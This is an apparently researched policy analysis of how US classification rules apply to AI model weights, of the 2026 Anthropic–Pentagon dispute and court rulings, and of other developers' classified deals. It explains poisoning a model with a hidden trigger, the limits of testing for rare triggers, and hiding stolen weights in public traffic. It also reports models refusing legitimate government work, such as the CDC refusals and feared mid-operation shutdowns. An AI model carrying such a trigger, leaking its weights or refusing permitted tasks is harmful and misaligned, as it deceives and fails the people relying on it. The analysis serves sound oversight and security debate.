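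An agency can still classify information the government produces about the delivered copy, such as which operation uses the model, what instructions officers give it and how well it answers secret questions. Someone who obtained this information from the network could do damage without taking the weights.

The table follows one weights file from the computers that trained it to a Secret network.

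| Where the file is | Main rules | What the rules chiefly protect |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster in a commercial data center | Company policy, the data center contract, trade secret law and export law | The developer's property, and technology the government has restricted |
| Servers for ordinary customers | The same, plus customer contracts and privacy law | The developer's property and its customers' data |
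| Government cloud at IL5 | FedRAMP High and Defense Department controls | The agency's sensitive unclassified data |
| A drive on its way to a classified site | The delivery agreement, and whatever precautions the developer chooses | The developer's property |
| Secret network run by a contractor | NISPOM and the conditions of the system's authorization | Classified information on the system |
| Secret network run by an agency | The agency's own security rules | Classified information on the system |
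| A worn-out disk from that network | The rules of the network it came from | Traces of classified files |

Classification rules begin to cover a copy of the weights when it is installed on a classified system. If a courier loses the drive on the way to the site, the loss may be a disaster for the developer, but nobody has lost classified information. After installation, an administrator who copies the same file onto a personal laptop commits a serious security violation. Meanwhile, the developer continues to serve the model to the public from its ordinary data centers.

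The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information* makes contractors responsible for classified information in their custody or under their control. On a contractor's network, that responsibility falls on the host, such as Palantir. A developer that hands over unclassified weights and has no access to the network holds nothing that this rule covers.

NISPOM requires a cleared company to tell the FBI if it suspects espionage at any of its locations, so a theft from the training cluster might trigger a report even though the work there is unclassified. This duty covers only reporting after the fact and sets no standard for preventing theft.

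### Creating government control by contract

An agency could try to get the claim it lacks by contract, and there are several ways to write one.

The simplest way to bring a model's weights under classification rules is for the government to buy them outright. An official could then classify them once the other conditions were met. The developer would have to stop serving that model to the public, so it would want a price that made up for the lost sales. The department normally buys licenses instead, which leave ownership with the developer.

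An agency could also pay a developer to train a model under a classified contract, following the agency's instructions on what to treat as secret. The weights would then be information produced for the government. Defense companies have worked this way for decades, and the classification rules don't prevent an AI company from doing the same. But this would create a separate military model and leave the commercial one unchanged.

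A contract could go further by letting the developer keep its commercial model but giving an agency authority over who may access the weights. It is uncertain whether this would count as control. The regulatory definition refers to the agency "that originates information", and here the developer originated it, which is a strong textual argument against control. But an agency that originates information has usually produced it or paid someone to do so, and if control also required that, the word "control" would add little to the executive order's condition. There would be a reasonable case for control if the agency had to approve every person with access, but not if the contract only required better locks and logs, because the developer would still decide whom to let in.

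There is no known agreement of this kind for a frontier model. The redacted parts of the 2025 agreements could contain one, although a developer would have had little reason to accept it for a commitment of about $2 million.

The ownership condition comes from an executive order, which the President could replace without the developers' consent, as the 2009 order replaced an earlier one. A new order could extend classification to dangerous private technology. It would be hard to enforce against companies with no government work, though, because the present order's sanctions apply to government employees and to contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. A developer might give up its contracts to escape the order, or sue, arguing that the government had restricted its speech or taken its property without compensation. Congress could provide a firmer basis by passing a law, as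 it did for nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear Restricted Data

Nuclear information is the main exception to the ownership requirement. The executive order leaves Restricted Data to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, this category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Information qualifies only if its release is also likely to create an undue risk to the country's defense and security.

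The Energy Department can classify such information even if a private person generated it without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can decide to do this, and the decision must be in writing. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, though it need not reveal any details.

Most of the physics that a commercial model can explain falls outside this power. The regulation presumes that mathematics, basic physics, chemistry and engineering are unclassified, along with general descriptions of how nuclear materials are made. It presumes that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data. Officials must also consider how widely known the information is, whether it would help terrorists or hostile governments, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. A model that explains fission is no different from a textbook in this respect,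 but one that could reliably work out a detailed bomb design would be a serious candidate for classification.

In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson point to the doctrine that nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment of its creation, whoever creates it. On this view, weights could be "born secret" if they contain nuclear information that users can retrieve. Zhang and Henderson think this is more likely for a model whose weights anyone can download. If a developer keeps the weights private and filters the answers, perhaps only a dangerous answer would be secret.

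The distinction makes sense for judging what a company has told the public, but it describes the weights less well, because filtering a model's answers removes nothing from the weights file. A spy who stole the file would get the nuclear information without the filter.

Zhang and Henderson's main precedent is a 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used interviews and public sources. The government argued that he had combined known facts in a way that revealed something new, and a federal judge temporarily blocked publication. Zhang and Henderson see a close parallel with a model that assembles a weapon design from scattered public documents, and they rate the chance of liability as high. A single preliminary ruling doesn't support so high an estimate. The government dropped the case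 after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the restriction was constitutional.

The born-secret doctrine is also hard to reconcile with the Energy Department's own procedure. If private information were automatically Restricted Data, it is not obvious why the Secretary would have to classify it in writing. A developer can more easily comply with a written decision than with a classification it has to guess at. Zhang and Henderson themselves ask the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them.

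The Energy Department is not known to have used this power on an AI model. Officials would struggle to mark a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons separately, as they can with paragraphs in a document, because that knowledge is spread through weights the model also uses for unrelated tasks. The department would have to classify the whole file or persuade the developer to train the dangerous knowledge out. So far the government and the developers have preferred tests and filters, such as the nuclear risk classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA.

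### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work. Defense agencies can inspect a patent application if its publication might harm national security. If an agency asks for secrecy, the patent office can order the inventor not to disclose the invention, even though the government has no property interest in it. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation for losses the order causes.

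The power to impose secrecy orders depends on a patent application, so it is a poor tool for protecting weights. A patent application describes an invention, such as a new way to train a model. Weights are the output of one training run, and a developer can protect them as a trade secret without describing them to anyone. If the developer never files an application, the patent office has nothing to put under a secrecy order.

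A secrecy order on a training method might stop a developer from publishing the method or selling it abroad, and it could raise awkward questions about products that already relied on it. It would not by itself classify the weights of every model trained that way. The patent office releases the number of orders in force but not their subjects, so some may cover AI inventions. None is publicly known to cover a frontier model.

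### Foreign researchers

If the government did find a legal way to classify commercial weights, staffing would be the first practical obstacle, because clearances normally require US citizenship. A noncitizen with a rare skill can sometimes get permission to see specific material up to the Secret level, but a research laboratory could not staff itself through these individual exceptions.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, says that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals. The institute wants tighter control of these companies, so its figure calls for some caution. Even if the true share were a third, a developer with 900 researchers would have to exclude 300 from its main models and get clearances for the other 600, some of whom would refuse the investigation or fail it.

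On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government export control directive telling it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Export law can do this because it restricts who may receive a technology, whether or not the government owns it. It also treats giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export.

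Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm noted that the two products were the same underlying model with different safeguards, so restricting only one would have left the model available under the other name.

Anthropic responded by turning off both models for every customer, American or not. The law firm's advice to clients suggests it did so because checking the nationality of whoever was behind each request would have been very hard to arrange in an evening. A request might come from a person typing into a chat window, a company's sales software, or an automated agent working for staff in several countries.

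The Commerce Department relaxed the order on June 26 for certain trusted partners. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department ended the restrictions on June 30, after a review of the national security concerns. Classification would be stricter than this directive because US citizenship would not be enough to use a classified model, as it is for an export-controlled one. A citizen would also need a clearance and an official reason.

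### Serving the public

Companies sell access to commercial models over the internet, and classified networks are separate from it. Anthropic said the model it had to withdraw was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". If its weights had been classified Secret, the company could not have run them on servers connected to the internet, and hardly any of those people would have been eligible to use the model.

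A developer could try to keep the benefits of both by putting the weights in a sealed data center and allowing only text to pass in and out through a narrow, monitored connection. The narrow connection would make theft harder because weight files are large. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* puts them in the terabytes and says copying them would be trivial for someone with "unthrottled" access.

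Throttling gives the company more time to notice the copying. One terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, but more than 11 days at one megabyte a second.

A large public service needs a high-bandwidth connection, though. If 100 million people each receive 10 kilobytes of text a day, which is a few pages, the total is a terabyte a day, as much data as the whole model. A thief with control of the servers could try to hide pieces of the weights in that traffic. The developer could inspect the traffic and limit how much each account receives, which would be a real improvement. But a sealed data center with a line to the public would still not be a classified system in the ordinary sense, because people without clearances would be using the model.

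### Data centers and cost

Developers train their largest models on more processors than classified facilities usually hold. Los Alamos's Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined CPU-GPU chips. El Capitan, which Lawrence Livermore uses for nuclear weapons simulations, has about 44,000 comparable processors, which shows that the government can run very large classified machines. But xAI said in 2025 that its Colossus site in Memphis had reached 200,000 processors, more than four times as many as El Capitan. Other developers were building at a similar scale.

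Adding guards and alarms to an existing commercial data center would not be enough to make it suitable for secrets. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) called for military-grade security at AI companies, drawing on a report by the consulting firm Gladstone AI. The report described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center, and Chinese-made parts that could let in spies or saboteurs. The essay compared the leading laboratories' security to Swiss cheese. It used these findings to show that better protection was urgent, but they also suggest that a developer would have to replace a lot of equipment before the government could approve the building for secrets.

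AI Frontiers suggests that the most straightforward approach would be to build new, fortress-like data centers modeled on SCIFs. A SCIF is normally a room or floor where people read documents and hold meetings. A training site needs enormous amounts of electricity and cooling, as well as technicians who constantly replace failed parts. Those technicians, and perhaps the electricians and cooling engineers, would need clearances or escorts.

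The extra cost would depend heavily on the design. Suppose a training site costs $10 billion and classified construction adds only 10%. The extra $1 billion would be 500 times what the Defense Department committed to each developer when it signed the 2025 agreements. Unless Congress paid, the developer would have to recover the money from customers, and the classified site could not serve most of them.

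The delay might hurt a developer more than the expense. Microsoft needed 18 months to prepare GPT-4 for an isolated cloud, and Anthropic's facility clearance also took 18 months. A developer whose models are a few months ahead of its rivals' could lose that lead while it waited for approvals. If it were the only company to accept such rules, its customers could buy a competitor's model. The government would have to impose the rules on all the leading developers at once, including any that wanted no defense work, and the current classification order gives it no power to do that.

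## 2026: the Anthropic dispute and who can alter a delivered model

The February 2026 dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic was about how the military was allowed to use Claude, but the department responded by declaring the company a security risk. Two federal courts then had to consider whether a developer can change a model, or switch it off, after handing it over.

### The dispute over permitted use

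In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department were negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services.

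By January, Anthropic had already loosened its policy for the department's suppliers to allow offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. During the talks, it agreed to give up most of its remaining limits but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, where a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He also argued that AI surveillance could use data about Americans in ways that existing law had not anticipated.

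The department held that the law, not a supplier, sets the limits on military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain." He later said the company's leaders had told him at a December 4 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. Anthropic denied wanting any such role and offered contract language disclaiming a veto. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because an exception by telephone may seem like a concession to the company offering it, while a commander in the middle of an operation would reasonably see it as asking permission.

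Neither excluded use seems to have been imminent. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington, says that Hegseth had never claimed any intent to use Claude for either purpose.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, the department would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The department was thus prepared to treat the company as either essential or a danger to national security. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, and the next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth ordered the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, a ban the government later conceded had no statutory basis. He also gave the department up to six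 months to replace Claude.

Despite this, the negotiations continued. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here." Anthropic received formal notice of the designations the same day.

### The two designations

Hegseth used two laws that let the department exclude a supplier from sensitive technology purchases. Congress wrote them to guard against sabotage and espionage. When Congress passed the newer one in 2018, it cited as examples Kaspersky, a Russian software company, and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic knew of no earlier case in which the government had publicly used that provision against any company.

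| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage, malicious functions, extraction of data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" the technology |
| Main safeguards | A written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and an explanation to Congress | The same finding, plus notice to the company and 30 days to reply, with an exception for urgent cases |
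| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

The department gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and canceled the July 2025 prototype agreement. Contractors could still use Claude for other customers but not on department work.

The factual case for both designations rested on a four-page memo that Michael signed on March 2. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He also warned of hidden backdoors and of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

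The warning about drift was the weakest part. A copy on a classified network has fixed weights, so data the developer collects elsewhere cannot make it worse. A new version may well behave differently, but only after someone installs it.

### Access before and after delivery

Anthropic asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case went on. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on April 8 because they did not want to make the military keep using an unwanted supplier during an active conflict. The court's *Order* (2026) also required both sides to address whether Anthropic could "affect the functioning" of its models before or after delivering the models or updates to them, and if so how. The judges had already observed that the department relied on Anthropic to provide regular updates for a model with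 built-in safeguards.

Anthropic answered two weeks later, relying on sworn statements. It said that it had "no back door or remote kill switch" for a running copy of the model, that its staff could not log in to a department system to modify or disable the model, and that it could not send changes the department had not approved. The California court later treated these facts as undisputed.

Michael had filed a new declaration in the appeals case that listed ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery. One of them involved the company's cleared engineers. Anthropic replied that only the department could give those engineers access to a deployed model, and that they would use it solely for the department's purposes and under its oversight. Under that arrangement, the company has no power of its own to intervene. The ordinary risk of a disloyal insider remains, but the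 department has long experience with that risk, and the clearance rules are meant to handle it.

Anthropic conceded more about the period before delivery, saying it could influence how its models worked for the department "only prior to operational deployment." It offered this as proof that it could not interfere with an operation. But the department is still exposed to what Anthropic does before deployment, because nearly everything the model does on a classified network results from work Anthropic did earlier on its own computers.

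| Stage | What Anthropic can affect | What the department can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | What the model learns, including what it refuses | Negotiate requirements, but not run the training |
| Delivery | Which version it offers, and when | Decline the new version and keep the old one |
| Testing | Nothing directly, though it responds to feedback | Test the model alongside cloud providers, and reject it |
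| Operation | Nothing, unless the department admits its engineers | Control access, or stop using the model |
| Replacement | The contents of the next model | Repeat the tests before installing it |

Training can lead a model to refuse tasks after it is delivered. The monitoring tool on Claude Gov cannot block anything, unlike the filters on commercial Claude. If Claude Gov refuses a task on a classified network, the cause is therefore probably its training or the instructions and software around it. Such a refusal does not require anyone at Anthropic to be monitoring the model.

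The government's lawyers repeatedly brought up a 2025 incident of this kind, in which the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice. The incident is good evidence that a developer's general safety choices can get in the way of legitimate government work, though it does little to support a claim of sabotage. The repair could take longer on an air-gapped network if it meant replacing the model.

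### From a remote switch to a poisoned update

The government's argument changed as the case went on. In a declaration of March 17, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed another declaration that left out the shutdown and discussed only the risk in updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling the California court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern." They argued that Anthropic might secretly change a new version in advance to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments.

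At the appeals hearing on May 19, Judge Katsas told the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" and said the department would still be left with an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Sharon Swingle, arguing for the government, suggested that the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines."

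Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, saw the change of argument as a sign that the official reasons were a pretext. She had grounds to, since a live shutdown switch would have been the most alarming fact in the case, and the department dropped that claim within days. On security, though, the second argument is much better than the first. Isolating a network prevents a developer from sending a shutdown command, but the network's operator deliberately brings each new model inside.

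Poisoning a model means training it to misbehave under conditions the attacker chooses. For example, a saboteur could add training examples that teach the model to give good answers until a particular phrase appears, and then to give subtly wrong ones. A checksum would confirm that the department received exactly the file the developer sent, but it would not show whether that file was already poisoned.

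Testing is most useful for detecting broad changes. If a new version refuses one in ten questions about targeting and the old version refused none, a few hundred test prompts should reveal the change. A rare trigger is much harder to find. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible sequences. A million test prompts with 300 different sequences in each would cover at most 0.03% of them.

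Fortune (2026) reported that Justice Department lawyers at a July 30 hearing called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that there are limits to how the Defense Department can evaluate them. This difficulty is real, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the department could trust the people who made the technology.

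Anthropic had strong replies on this point. Its lawyers argued that a company planning sabotage would have signed the department's contract quietly and stayed in the supply chain. A promise to allow all lawful uses would not have protected the department from such a company, yet the government told the California court in March that it would not have acted if Anthropic had accepted that term. The department also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin pointed out that the government had offered no evidence to explain these dealings, though an agency might accept some risk to get a valuable cybersecurity tool.

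### Two courts, two outcomes

Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation on August 27. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and found that openly insisting on contract terms did not resemble such acts. She wrote that many technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. Without reason to suspect that Anthropic would do so, the department had only its complaint that the company was difficult and had publicly criticized the department.

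She also found serious faults in the procedure. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating with the company. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered less intrusive measures, such as ending the contract. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond. Her order left the department free to choose another supplier.

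Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals case, thought she had given too little weight to what the military needs from a supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) stressed the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an AI company reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, but the courts divided on whether it justifies a designation that Congress designed for saboteurs.

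The appeals court upheld the Section 4713 designation on September 25, in an opinion that Katsas wrote and Rao joined. They held that the department had enough grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. In their view, the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology, and he had stayed within his powers under the statute and the Constitution.

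Their central worry, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), was the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. This could happen without anyone at Anthropic reaching a running copy. A model that had learned to refuse certain tasks might stop in the middle of one, and each update could bring new refusals. This reading fits Katsas's remark in May about setting the live switch aside, and the judges' observation in April that the department depended on Anthropic for updates.

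The danger is real, but calling it a supply chain risk stretches the term. The two limits in dispute were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce on the department's systems, and deleting them would not have changed the model's weights. A model might refuse to help with an autonomous weapon even if the contract allowed it, or help even if the contract forbade it. If the department was concerned about refusals built in by training, it needed commitments about how the model would behave and tests to check them, and an "any lawful use" clause by itself provides neither.

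Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that she argued Anthropic "did fall" within the statutory definition of a supply chain risk, but that would have supported the majority. The summary almost certainly omits a "not" by mistake. If so, her view was close to Lin's, that a public disagreement with a supplier is not the threat Congress had in mind.

The courts may have reached different outcomes without disagreeing about the technology. Lin found that Anthropic could not access a delivered model, and Katsas had been willing to assume as much. Differences in the statutes explain part of the split. Section 3252 refers to an adversary who may "subvert" a system, while Section 4713 uses "manipulate", which is arguably broader. In a September filing, the department told the appeals court that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US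 government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But both designations relied on Michael's memo, so much of the difference in outcome probably comes from how far each court was willing to defer to the secretary's prediction about what Anthropic might do.

Losing one of the two designations made little practical difference to the department, because the other still keeps Claude out of its contracts. The California ruling matters more outside the department, because it blocked Trump's ban at other agencies and Hegseth's order barring contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

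On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and its summary records neither a decision on the request nor a settlement. Another appeals court had paused the government's appeal against Lin's earlier temporary order, at both sides' request, until the Washington judges ruled.

### Dependence on the next version

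An isolated network protects a delivered model from interference by its maker. Anthropic could not have withdrawn Claude from the department's classified systems on February 27, and the department could plan on six more months of use while accusing the company of being a saboteur.

The protection is most complete for a department that never updates its model. The developer has no new opportunity to alter an approved model that has worked for a year, although the model could still contain a trigger from its original training. But the model falls behind as better ones appear, and an adversary may be using those. Each new version the department accepts is the result of months of training on computers the department neither runs nor secures.

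The department's framing of this as a question about Anthropic's loyalty is too narrow. A disaffected employee or a foreign intelligence service could poison a training run without the company's knowledge. The developer would then deliver the damaged model in good faith, and its honest assurances would offer no protection. Michael's side raised concerns about Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals, but as the company replied, many leading AI developers employ them.

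Excluding Anthropic did not address any of this. The companies that replaced it on classified networks also train their models on their own commercial systems, so the department now relies on several developers' training processes instead of Anthropic's. Using several suppliers helps security somewhat, because officials can compare their models' answers and switch if one goes wrong. But it also gives intruders more training sites to attack and the department more updates to test.

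## 2026: OpenAI, Google, xAI and others move onto classified networks

At the height of the dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, Claude was the only model from the four developers that the Defense Department had built into its classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. DISA had authorized Microsoft to host OpenAI's models for Secret data ten months earlier, but this only permitted the department to use them. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government applications. By September, however, the department had moved most of its classified AI work to those other companies.

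### The agreements of February to May

xAI signed first. Its February agreement let the department use the Grok model in classified settings, although people who spoke to Axios doubted that Grok was a like-for-like substitute for Claude, as Executive Gov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* noted. OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, the day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed." Google followed in April.

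On May 1 the department announced agreements with eight companies. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (by then xAI's owner) have proprietary models whose weights they keep private, while Nvidia and the startup Reflection make models whose weights anyone can download. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly provide the clouds on which models run. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven, leaving out Oracle.

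The announcement did not mean that all eight companies were already working on classified networks. DefenseScoop could not establish whether every company had the necessary authorization, and the department did not answer its questions. A Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that some companies had active contracts, while others had agreements and would get formal contracts later. In early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

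By September, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks with Anthropic, was telling reporters how military users on classified systems compared ChatGPT with Grok. He didn't mention user reactions to Google's Gemini, so there is less evidence that the military was regularly using Gemini on those systems.

Michael gave two reasons for using several suppliers. The department had learned from its experience with Anthropic that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner," and a sole supplier might fall behind its competitors and leave the military with a second-rate model. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told DefenseScoop that having several models would also help users learn where each one is weak by comparing their answers.

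### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's terms are the best known because the company published some of them the day after it signed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes three protections besides the contract's limits on use: cloud-only deployment, safety filters run by OpenAI, and OpenAI employees with security clearances who work with the government.

Under the cloud-only term, the department does not get OpenAI's models on "edge devices", meaning computers outside a data center, such as one inside a vehicle or a drone. OpenAI presents this as a barrier to fully autonomous weapons, but a model in a data center could still send instructions to a weapon over a radio link. The term is more convincing as protection for the model weights. An enemy who shot down a drone carrying a model might recover the weights from the wreckage, while a guarded data center is much harder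 to capture.

OpenAI has set three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It calls its filters and related controls a "safety stack." Some are classifiers, smaller models that read prompts and answers and flag or block the ones that break a rule. OpenAI says it keeps full control of the stack, will run and update the classifiers, and can "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed."

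OpenAI probably could not do all this from its own offices. Classifiers for an isolated network have to run inside it, and their results are likely to be classified because they describe secret prompts. Someone with a clearance and a need to know would have to read them there. A new classifier would also have to go through the same transfer and approval as a new model. OpenAI's control would therefore depend on its cleared staff and on the cooperation of whoever runs the cloud. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reported that OpenAI would enforce its limits partly through technical systems it still planned to build when it signed.

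If OpenAI's description is accurate, the department gave it more influence over a running system than Anthropic had. Claude Gov's monitoring tool cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read its results. A classifier that can block answers could stop a task mid-operation, which is the kind of failure Michael warned about when he called Anthropic a risk. Accepting OpenAI's classifiers is consistent with that warning only if the department can overrule them or switch them off. Such a power would most naturally appear in the "System Oversight" section of the February 27 amendment, which the government redacted in full.

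The same amendment is the only independent source on the engineers' role. The Intercept reported that it provides for OpenAI to embed engineers who help government employees install and use the system, and allows the department to send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. OpenAI describes cleared engineers and safety researchers as "in the loop" and counts them as a safeguard, but the released language describes technical support. An engineer who helps a command build a workflow may well notice misuse, but would not necessarily have the authority to stop it.

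It is also unclear what the engineer could do next. On March 25, Mark Warner and five other Democratic senators asked OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI whether cleared engineers had any way to alert "uncleared corporate leadership" to misuse (U.S. Senate, 2026). An engineer who told an uncleared chief safety officer about a secret operation would commit a security violation. NISPOM requires the senior manager of a cleared company to hold a clearance. That executive might be able to hear the complaint if the customer agreed that the executive needed to know, but the board and most of the safety staff could not.

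OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes" and then refers to existing law and policy. The company says this fixes the rules in force when it signed, so later policy changes would not loosen them. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons by date, but it bars OpenAI's models from directing weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms, but it did not say what would then happen to the copy of the model on the classified cloud.

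OpenAI amended the terms within days. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out in Fortune that the government can legally buy Americans' personal data from brokers, and that analyzing enough of it with AI could amount to mass surveillance. On March 2 OpenAI published new language that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. The prohibition covers only intentional surveillance, and the department is best placed to judge its own intentions.

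The published terms do not cover OpenAI's commercial copies of its models. OpenAI made no public commitment about how it would protect the weights on its own servers, how it would vet the staff who train new models, or whether it would let the department inspect its security or vetting.

### The disputed "mission models"

The contract paper called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates", which raises the question of which weights OpenAI agreed to deliver. OpenAI and the department both describe the paper as a draft. Department spokesperson Jacob Bliss told The Intercept that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI." The word "active" does not rule out an earlier contract that the department has since replaced, although OpenAI said it had never agreed to such language.

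The February 27 amendment contains the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government redacted everything beneath it. The heading suggests that the signed agreement still covers mission models in some form, but it doesn't show how they differ from the commercial ones.

Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist at the AI Now Institute, interpreted "minimal refusal" as "little or no safeguards." That is possible, but a model can refuse fewer requests and still have limits. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to prioritize targets for drone strikes, a request a military planner might legitimately make. OpenAI said in February that it would not provide "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It could keep that promise with a mission model trained to accept more military tasks but still refuse other requests.

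Such training would also create a second set of weights, which a thief could use for some military work without first removing the refusals. OpenAI has not disclosed where it keeps the original of any such model.

### Google's and xAI's terms

Google and xAI have published far less. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the two companies' classified agreements. The Google and xAI documents it already had contained no section on system oversight, but the developers' protections might be in those not yet released.

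*Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* (The Decoder) presumed that the other seven companies had accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI. OpenAI had asked the department to offer its terms to every AI company, and the May announcement used the phrase "lawful operational use" for all eight. Even if the usage terms were the same, the security terms could differ. Oracle could host models without running anyone's safety filters, and a cloud-only condition would do little to contain a model that anyone can download. One contractor said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). OpenAI's published terms fit that description, so the statement may be about OpenAI rather than another company.

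| Company | Main contribution | Known security terms | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private-weight models | Cloud only, OpenAI's own filters, cleared engineers | OpenAI's account; a partly redacted amendment confirms the engineers |
| Google | Gemini, with private weights | Google has not published any for classified use | Released papers contain no oversight section |
| xAI, under SpaceX | Grok, with private weights | xAI has not published any for classified use | Released papers contain no oversight section |
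| Nvidia and Reflection | Open-weight models | The companies' terms are not public | The department's announcement |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | Clouds | DISA's IL6 rules apply to Secret data; contract terms are not public | DISA's guides |

In the week of the May announcement, hundreds of Google employees urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work, arguing that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge. The clearance system does prevent most of the researchers who train Gemini from learning what it does on a Secret network.

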